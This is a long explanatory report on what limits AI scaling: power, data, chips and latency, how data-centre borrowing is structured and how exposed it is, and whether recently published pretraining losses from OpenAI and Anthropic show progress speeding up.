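The difficulty with electricity is how long new supply takes. A gas plant ordered in 2026 may not deliver power until 2029 or later. Connecting to an existing plant is faster but can lead to disputes. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and two utilities challenged the deal because they thought it let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs. The Andreessen Horowitz partners expect new data centres to need 44 gigawatts by 2028 and the grid to add only about 25. Companies would have to cover the gap with their own generators or build fewer data centres.

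Power limits how quickly developers can expand much more than how much they can eventually build. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's planned Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

### Data

Under the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, enlarging a network without adding training data can lower its loss only to a limit. The largest model in the earlier table, trained on 20 trillion tokens, had a predicted loss about 0.061 above the floor. An infinitely large network trained on the same number of tokens would still be about 0.028 above it, entirely because of the lack of data.

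There is still a lot of unused text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training. After allowing for quality, access and repeated use, it estimated that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030. The range is wide because much of the web is repetitive or badly written, and nobody knows how much of it would be worth training on.

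DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, a twelfth of the low estimate. If training compute grows fivefold a year and developers scale data with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the number of tokens will grow about 2.2-fold a year. Starting from V4-Pro, developers would reach the low estimate in about three years and the high one in about eight. They would reach both sooner if they trained smaller models on more text to save on inference.

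The simplest way to stretch the supply of text is to repeat it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models on varying amounts of repeated text. Training for up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as training on the same quantity of new text, but the benefit faded with further passes. At the growth rate above, going from one pass to four would postpone a shortage by less than two years. Epoch AI's estimates already allow for some repetition, so the gain from repetition can't be added on top of them.

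Developers can also train on text that a model has written, known as synthetic data. It works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, because the developer can discard wrong ones. Epoch AI speculated that synthetic data could substantially increase the supply of training data but didn't include it in the estimates.

Generating synthetic data takes compute, though. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on it, so total compute rises by a third if the developer keeps every token. If only one token in four is good enough to keep, generating the text takes more compute than training on it. Synthetic data can therefore relieve a shortage of text, but it uses more of the chips and power that are already scarce.

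### Latency

Even with unlimited chips, a developer couldn't finish a training run in an afternoon. The training program has to update the weights after each batch of text before it starts the next one. For each update, the data has to pass through the network's layers in order and then back, and the chips have to exchange their results. More chips let the program process a larger batch in the same time, but they don't shorten this sequence very much.

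Suppose each batch holds 50 million tokens. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would then require 660,000 updates. If each update takes at least two seconds, the run lasts at least 15 days, however many chips the developer has.

Larger batches would mean fewer updates. The program averages the suggested changes over all the text in a batch. With a small batch this average is noisy, so more text makes each update better. Beyond what is called the critical batch size, the average is already accurate, so more text adds little and extra chips mostly waste compute.

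The latency limit is tighter for bigger models because they usually have more layers and train on more data. Pretraining is still far from this limit. Epoch AI estimated that latency would begin to prevent training runs at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 6,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Faster connections between chips, or methods that make larger batches useful, could raise the limit.

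Reinforcement learning may run into delays much earlier, because the model has to write each answer one token at a time before the answer can be scored. An answer of 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes about 17 minutes. If each update had to wait for such an answer, a thousand updates would take about 12 days, and Microsoft AI's run had many thousands. Developers can reduce the delay by having the model write later answers while it is still learning from earlier ones, but the later answers then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

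### Who runs out of what first

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit training first and chip manufacturing second. This looks about right for the largest American cloud companies. Amazon has chips that it can't switch on. *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), a running assessment of the industry by the newsletter Second Order by TKN, also identifies power as the main obstacle at Google and Meta, and power and cooling at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Worldwide, memory is probably the tighter limit through 2027, because it caps the number of AI chips available to buy. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so for them both shortages mean higher prices and longer waits. There is little sign yet that data or latency is holding back pretraining at any of these companies.

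For the Chinese developers Alibaba and Baidu, by contrast, the main obstacle is a shortage of chips, according to the newsletter. American export controls are largely responsible for the shortage.

The controls cover memory as well as finished chips. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customers bought an estimated 7 million HBM stacks from Samsung in December 2024 alone, before new restrictions effectively closed that market. AI chips designed in China need fast memory too, so the restrictions make it harder for Chinese companies to replace Nvidia's products with their own. The United States later relaxed its policy on finished chips somewhat. By early 2026 it was allowing limited exports of Nvidia's H200, subject to a 25% fee and a security review, according to Ornn Compute, a newsletter on the market for computing power.

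Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this route by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The estimate is plausible, since a company with half the compute needs about twice as long for the same experiments and training runs. But this is the worst case, and the rule's effect will depend on how many licences the US government grants and how strictly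 it enforces the remaining restrictions.

Scarcity also gives developers a strong reason to use less compute. DeepSeek, for example, redesigned attention to save compute, and its V4-Pro model still came within months of the frontier. A shortage of chips can therefore slow a developer down without stopping its models from improving.

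## Can the industry raise enough capital?

The unpowered chips in Amazon's warehouses lose value while they sit unused. On the depreciation schedule Cottier and colleagues used, $5 billion worth of chips would lose about $130 million in value in a month. Such delays matter more now because in 2026 some of the largest AI companies began spending more on chips, buildings and power equipment than their businesses brought in. They now depend on lenders and shareholders for the difference.

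### One gigawatt

A data-centre campus that draws one gigawatt costs about $41 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). The estimate starts from a 200-megawatt campus. Cooling and other overheads use a sixth of the power, which leaves enough for about 1,170 racks with 72 Nvidia GPUs each. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, or about $66,000 per GPU. The building adds $2.2 billion and the power infrastructure $0.4 billion.

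Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, counting only the power used by computing equipment, while Van Nieuwerburgh counts all the power the campus draws. On Epoch AI's basis, his estimate would be about $49 billion, so the two differ more than it seems. Part of the difference is probably because he assumes servers with a newer Nvidia model.

To find the yearly cost, suppose the owner writes off the computing equipment over five years and everything else over twenty. Epoch AI estimates that electricity, maintenance and other running costs come to $0.9 billion a year.

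| | Up-front cost | Assumed life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $28 billion | 5 years | $5.6 billion |
| Building and power infrastructure | $13 billion | 20 years | $0.65 billion |
| Running costs | | | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $41 billion | | about $7 billion |

This leaves out interest and any return for shareholders. Epoch AI includes them by counting 24% of the price of the servers and 13% of the price of the facility as an annual cost. At those rates, the same campus costs about $9.3 billion a year.

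The cost of the buildout depends most on how long the chips last. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. In *Tracking Trillions* (2026), Lee and Greenbaum of Goldman Sachs also treat chip life as the most influential assumption in estimates of the buildout's cost. Nvidia releases a better design every year, which pushes owners to replace their chips early. But its older A100 and H100 chips still rent for enough to suggest useful lives of at least five or six years. Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge that the current shortage may explain those rents. If so, useful lives would shorten once supply caught up.

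The twenty-year life of the buildings is also doubtful, because some data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips. But halving the life of the buildings and power infrastructure would add only $0.65 billion a year, much less than shortening the life of the chips by a year or two.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

Capital expenditure (capex) at Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026. That would be the first time capex exceeded the five companies' combined operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests any.

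Between 2023 and early 2026, capex grew about 70% a year while operating cash flow grew about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that if these trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

Third-quarter results largely confirmed the trend. The capex plans below come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the cash flows come from *Five Tech Giants Report Earnings, Three with Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. All figures are in billions of dollars.

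| | 2026 capex plan, in January | 2026 capex plan, in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | +18.6 |

Under Epoch AI's trends for each company, Alphabet would have reached this point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year. Alphabet's unusual expenses included a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union, but its free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine.

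All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI made its calculation in June, and their profits were growing. A company can report a profit while spending more cash than it takes in because it deducts the cost of a server from its profits gradually.

The shortfall will probably be larger in 2027. Yicai reports that the industry expects capex of $1.3 trillion that year. If operating cash flow is just under $800 billion in 2026 and grows by another 23% in 2027, the companies will have to find more than $300 billion elsewhere. A forecast in CFi.CN's *Tech Giants Issue Debt to Fund AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts the low point for cash flow at −$200 billion, also in 2027, assuming earnings before interest, tax and depreciation grow 30% a year. The rating agency S&P expects six companies (these five and SpaceX) to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

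Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres in the United States by 2032. This construction, plus early spending on another 118 gigawatts to be completed later, would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. None of the country's earlier booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications took as large a share of the economy. Owning and running the 183 gigawatts would then cost about $1.3 trillion a year before interest, at $7 billion per gigawatt.

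That is a high forecast. Lee and Greenbaum use expected sales of Nvidia's chips to estimate a total of $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031. Their yearly average is about the same, but it covers the whole world.

### How a lab borrows beyond its means

Microsoft and Alphabet can each pay for most of their equipment with their own cash, but Anthropic and OpenAI can't. When Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its annualized revenue (the latest month's or quarter's revenue, scaled up to a year) was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how Anthropic has since obtained most of that sum without borrowing it directly.

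The largest part is a $34.5 billion loan for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps make. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this purpose (a special purpose vehicle). Its owner is Atlas SP Partners, a subsidiary of the investment firm Apollo, which put in $0.8 billion of its own money, according to Dong Jing.

Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years. Based on that commitment, investors lend money to the vehicle in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the vehicle never borrows far ahead of deliveries. The vehicle buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the interest and repay the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

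The debt comes in three tranches, which differ in their interest rates and in who gets paid first.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Banks |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Institutions such as Apollo's insurance company, Athene |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | |

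If the vehicle runs short of money, the A1 and A2 lenders get their money back before the B lenders receive anything. Broadcom also protects the A lenders. After a default, it can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and if the sale doesn't raise enough to repay the A lenders, Broadcom pays the rest, up to a reported $29 billion. People call this vendor financing because Broadcom, though it lends nothing up front, is using its good credit to help a customer buy its products.

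The guarantee makes the loan cheaper. The A2 rate is 2.75 percentage points below the B rate, a difference of $660 million a year in interest on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper limit on the value of the guarantee, because A2 lenders would accept a lower rate anyway in return for being repaid before B lenders.

Borrowing this way is still a heavy commitment. If the lease repaid the whole loan in five equal annual instalments at an average rate of 6%, Anthropic would owe about $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly all the revenue it had when it announced the plan, and the payments would not cover the data centres or electricity.

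Anthropic's data centres depend on a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. A cloud company, Fluidstack, rents the sites and leases the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of these sites, Lake Mariner in New York, the debt carries 7.75% interest despite Google's support. Epoch AI thinks lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on what Google has promised.

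Other suppliers do much the same. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of any capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave fails to sell by early 2032, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. This commitment makes lenders more willing to accept CoreWeave's Nvidia chips as collateral.

### Who loses if demand fails

Suppose Anthropic defaulted after the vehicle had drawn the full $34.5 billion and repaid none of it, and the racks sold for $15 billion. The A lenders would receive that $15 billion and another $15 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders and Atlas would lose all $5.3 billion they had put in. Because Broadcom guarantees up to $29 billion, the A lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom couldn't pay.

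A default partway through the lease is more realistic. After two years of equal instalments, the vehicle would owe $21.9 billion. If the racks had lost value at the rate Cottier and colleagues found for AI chips, they would be worth about $18.5 billion. Atlas would lose its stake first, and the B lenders would bear most of the $3.4 billion shortfall. Broadcom would therefore have little to pay at normal depreciation. But the margin is thin and would disappear if chips improved somewhat faster than usual or few buyers wanted used TPUs.

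If better chips arrive early and Anthropic stays solvent, Anthropic bears the loss, because its payments stay the same for five years even if competitors can rent newer chips for much less. Companies that own their chips face a similar loss. In an example from Lee and Greenbaum, a $50,000 chip written off over five years costs its owner $10,000 a year. If the chip becomes uneconomic to run after three years, the owner still has $20,000 left to write off.

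A vendor guarantee offers limited protection because the supplier is likely to be in trouble at the same time as its customer. If demand for AI slumped, Anthropic would earn less, Broadcom would sell fewer chips, and used racks would sell for less. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that arrangements like this transform risk rather than eliminate it, and make the connections between companies harder to see.

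Much of the borrowing is hard to see. Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026) reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for the buildout by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023. The Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of additional leases and guarantees, none of which appears as debt on the companies' balance sheets. The Bank of England puts the total for the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at just over $4 trillion, including their debt, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). These are commitments, not expected losses, and companies will pay most of them if demand holds up.

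Economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements call such obligations "shadow borrowing". Insurers and private credit funds hold much of the debt, and banks provide credit lines to the vehicles. A serious fall in demand for AI could therefore cause losses for savers and pension funds that did not knowingly invest in it.

### Did money run short in late 2026?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Investors had lent almost $50 billion to fund the plans of a company with less than $9 billion of annualized revenue, including $4.5 billion without a guarantee. The companies behind the chip loan say it is the first in a series that will finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Epoch AI expects each loan that performs well to make the next one larger and cheaper.

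The timing weakens this argument a little. Epoch AI considers the case a good test because much of the financing came together before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. But the chip loan, about 70% of the total, closed only in June 2026, according to Dong Jing. By then Anthropic was already a large company. Its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May, and it had just raised $65 billion from shareholders.

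Scale is a bigger difficulty. If the planned 20 gigawatts needed guarantees in the same proportion, suppliers would have to promise up to $580 billion. Their exposure falls as labs make payments, so it would peak below that figure, but it isn't obvious that a few companies could credibly promise even half as much.

In October, lenders were still willing to make larger deals. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion to finance more Broadcom chips for Anthropic, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. However, Blackstone told investors in the deal that it expected Anthropic to receive a credit rating in the BB range after listing its shares. That is below investment grade, the level many institutions require. Blackstone had earlier expected an investment-grade rating before 2027, as Cailian Press reports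 in *Are AI Giants Under Financing Pressure?* (2026).

After technology shares fell steeply at the end of October, OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and its planned valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to Ma's *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (2026). It had secured commitments for about $11 billion, and Anthropic's planned share sale was competing for some of the same investors. Investors were still funding OpenAI, but they resisted the amount and price it had first sought. Even the reduced valuation was almost 50% higher than the $852 billion at which it had raised money in March.

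In the same week, S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative. It expects Meta's free operating cash flow to be −$22 billion in 2026, −$71 billion in 2027 and −$39 billion in 2028. It also expects Meta's debts, including leases, to rise from about 0.1 times its earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times as early as 2027. S&P would consider a downgrade if the ratio passed 1.0. Most of the increase would come from leasing data centres. S&P also thinks Meta has fewer ways to earn money from its investment than competitors that rent out computing capacity. Meta disagrees with the assessment.

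A negative outlook is only a warning, and Meta kept its strong AA− rating. It also announced plans to raise $95 billion by issuing shares, which would cover more than two-thirds of the $132 billion shortfall S&P forecasts over the three years. A committee of its directors advised raising money early, "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". The committee's concern is better evidence that capital is scarce than most executives' warnings, because Meta was prepared to sell part of the company in response.

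Ma's *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (2026) reports other signs of strain. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank was approaching its limit on lending to the sector. This is only one bank, and banks can make room by selling loans to other investors. Apollo and Blackstone had already passed about half of the Anthropic chip loan to other investors when they announced it. The chief executives of Broadcom, Nvidia and the investment company BlackRock all spoke of scarce capital or fierce competition for it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was referring to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Neoclouds' shares and bonds had fallen sharply earlier in October.

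Bank of America's analysts replied that money remained ample for investment-grade companies and for projects with a supplier's guarantee. The bank had a stake in the question, since it was helping to finance Anthropic's chips, but the bond market supports its view. Between 29 October and 5 November, Moltzen reports, four companies raised $50 billion plus €15 billion for data centres. At the end of November, companies with investment-grade ratings still paid only about 0.7 percentage points more than the US government to borrow, according to CFi.CN. However, lenders were charging Oracle more than before, and had begun to look harder at whether projects would finish on time and what collateral backed them.

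The large companies have not cut their spending plans for lack of money either. The four in Fitzgerald's table now expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, slightly less at the top end than they expected in July. The reduction came from Microsoft, because other companies were late delivering capacity it had ordered. In late 2026, physical shortages still limited these companies more than finance did.

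Weaker borrowers, such as neoclouds without a guarantee, may have to pay much more to borrow or may be unable to borrow at all. The labs rent some of their computing from neoclouds. If investors become more selective, labs will depend even more on a few suppliers and cloud companies with strong credit. Higher borrowing costs could also slow the buildout even if loans remain available. Matt Brill, who manages investment-grade credit at Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine how fast the buildout proceeds.

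### How much revenue would justify the investment?

Lenders will keep financing data centres only if they expect the equipment to pay for itself. The research firm Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments. It expects their data centres to generate at most $3.6 trillion from AI services for businesses and consumers.

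Suppose AI revenue came to $100 billion in 2026, a round figure for illustration. If it doubled every year, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be $3.1 trillion, a little below Gartner's ceiling. For the total to reach $8.5 trillion, revenue would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Anthropic has recently grown much faster than that, but the whole industry would have to sustain the 2.7-fold rate for four years. Industry revenue in 2030 would then be over $5 trillion, or about 15% of American GDP at the average level implied by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures.

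Gartner's gap may overstate the problem. Chips that a company buys in 2029 will earn most of their revenue after 2030, and buildings last much longer, so a comparison that stops at the end of the decade can include costs but leave out the revenue that pays for them. If revenue doubled each year, the industry would earn $1.6 trillion in 2030, about as much as it would cost that year to own and run Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 gigawatts with a normal return on capital. But that would leave nothing for staff or for data centres in other countries, and it is optimistic to assume that revenue will double every year.

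Lee and Greenbaum describe how a shortage of power or labour could delay projects and lead to a shortage of money. If enough projects stall, investors start to doubt that revenue will arrive in time, and companies postpone or shrink their next projects. Lee and Greenbaum think the industry has avoided this so far, but only narrowly.

How companies use their chips also affects how soon they get their money back. Chips that serve customers earn revenue immediately, while chips that train a model earn nothing until the model is on sale. A lab that trained less often would owe the same lease payments but could use more of its existing chips to earn revenue, provided that customers still wanted its older models.

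## Does more training still produce better models?

A lab that trains less often will lose customers if its next models would have been much better than the ones it already sells. In late 2024, some people in the industry thought new models would soon stop being much better than existing ones. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had told several publications that their next models were falling short of expectations. All three companies were shifting from pretraining to methods such as fine-tuning and letting a model work through several steps at inference.

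Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, supported this by pointing to large models that the leading labs had not released. For about a year, the labs had released smaller models that performed surprisingly well, but no bigger model that was dramatically better than the best existing models. OpenAI had not released a large model called Orion, and Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus but not delivered it. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for access to its strongest reasoning model, so Lee reasoned that a much better large model would have sold even at a high price. He also quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who predicted that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end", arguing that computing power was growing while the supply of text was not.

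People who spoke of diminishing returns may have meant only that each improvement took far more compute than the last, as the scaling laws had predicted since 2020. Or they may have meant that the largest training runs had started to improve models less than the scaling laws predicted. Outsiders couldn't check this stronger claim because the labs kept their training losses secret.

### OpenAI's loss figures

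OpenAI gave up some of this secrecy on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published the pretraining losses of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls the measure log-perplexity and proposes that labs use it in shared safety standards. OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

The losses are easier to understand as probabilities. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, or 40%. A later model reached about 0.76, or 47%, and began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

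Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is recent. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 predicted the code hardly any better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, was an exception. It had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out the following year. Orion, which Lee took as a sign of failure, was OpenAI's earlier name for GPT-4.5, and the model predicted text better than its predecessors. OpenAI's next few models had higher losses again. A larger network needs more compute for every token it produces, and for a time the company seems to have preferred models that were cheaper to run.

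METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two connected straight lines. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

The factor of seven is uncertain because it depends on how the trend is fitted. A fall of 0.022 a year between 2022 and February 2026 totals between 0.07 and 0.09, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone is 0.08. The first line therefore averages one early drop and a long period with little change. If the fit had started at GPT-4, the first slope would have been smaller and the ratio larger. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article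 on a Swedish news site, reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

The second line covers only about nine months, in which the loss fell by roughly 0.12. The fit estimates four quantities (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) from about a dozen points, so one unusual model could move the break or change the second slope considerably. The fall doesn't depend on the fit, though, and it is much larger than anything in the three years before it.

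### Problems with the test

OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

One possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and the published losses may not be corrected for this. A larger vocabulary allows longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so a model that predicts the text equally well gets a higher loss per token. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96, a difference as large as two years of change on METR's first line. An uncorrected switch would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and make the later break look sharper. This switch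 couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Ord also objects to the use of code, because developers have emphasized it more in recent models, so the loss on code may have fallen faster than the loss on other text. Ivanov partly checks this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured the losses of 19 open models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses agreed closely, and his main result was about the same whichever he used. This suggests that code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general, although OpenAI's internal code is a much narrower sample than Ivanov's.

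Comparisons between labs are harder still. Labs use different tokenizers and different test data, and some text is easier to predict. A loss of 0.8 on one company's repetitive internal code could come from a weaker model than a loss of 1.5 on another company's collection of novels. Ivanov could correct for tokenizers and give every model the same text because anyone can download an open model and read its probabilities. Only the developer can do this for a closed model.

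Even a fair comparison of losses could mislead. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any word containing the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

### Acceleration or backlog?

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. METR added the data to its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. METR also warns against comparing the two curves directly.

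Some readers took OpenAI's figures as a sign that AI research is speeding up. Mowshowitz thinks the figures should increase confidence that progress is accelerating. He quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and says that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If labs now find better training methods faster, the loss could fall faster even if compute grew no faster.

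A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues for a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problems in early 2026 and then got the delayed gains all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit.

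The timing after Spud is also consistent with a scale-up. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 or a closely related model, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months. That would have given OpenAI enough time to scale up in one or two overlapping steps, using chips it had acquired while pretraining stood still. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

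The backlog explanation looks stronger for OpenAI. It accounts for the flat years as well as the sudden fall, and GPT-4.5 shows that the company could already reach a lower loss in early 2025. It also explains why the break is less clear at Anthropic, which seems to have had no comparable pause. If this explanation is right, neither of METR's slopes is a good guide to OpenAI's underlying rate of progress. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took at most three years and eight months, an average of about 0.04 a year.

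However, problems inside OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. There may have been a genuine acceleration in addition to the effect of the backlog, but two noisy curves covering less than a year are weak evidence for it.

### Why benchmark scores did not jump as well

If base models suddenly began to improve several times faster, their benchmark scores should probably have risen faster too. METR looked for this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and in its own index, each of which combines the results of many tests into a single score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind METR's index. Neither index shows a break in early 2026.

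Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem or correct a mistake. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, because the tests behind the indices let models use output tokens flexibly, but only prediction affects the loss. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mostly in their use of tokens and its later ones mostly in prediction, the scores could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped.

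METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The indices may also have missed some of the change, since Kinniment and colleagues say the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. But good evidence from before 2026 supports the first half of the explanation, that scores rise while the loss stays flat.

### What reinforcement learning added

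*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Epoch AI gives the May 2024 version of GPT-4o a slightly higher score of 128.8, with an uncertainty range of about 124 to 131. With either score, GPT-4o is at least 20 points below o3. It was less than 3 points above the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

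Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning (RL). Developers measure loss on the base model, before RL, so it doesn't reflect gains from RL. Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower the loss either, according to overfeed.news, which cites OpenAI's post.

However, the 20 points don't measure the effect of RL alone. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, labs began using much more RL, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more compute at inference. These changes depend on one another, because RL teaches a model to reason productively at length, and the long reasoning takes extra compute every time someone uses the model. Some of o3's advantage therefore depends on using that extra compute each time.

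Anthropic had a similar experience. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale RL greatly increased capability, including on Epoch AI's index (the ECI), but barely changed loss. Anthropic released successive versions of Claude Sonnet while labs were making this shift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 on the ECI in June 2024. An October update, which users nicknamed Claude 3.6, set a new record for models without reasoning, so it must have scored above the 132.7 that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached a month earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, added an optional mode in which it reasons at length before answering.

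The change is visible across the industry. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI also fitted separate trends for reasoning models and other models, and found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast.

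One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on these conditions. If so, gains from RL may be concentrated in the kinds of work that labs train for, and a general index will overstate the improvement on other work.

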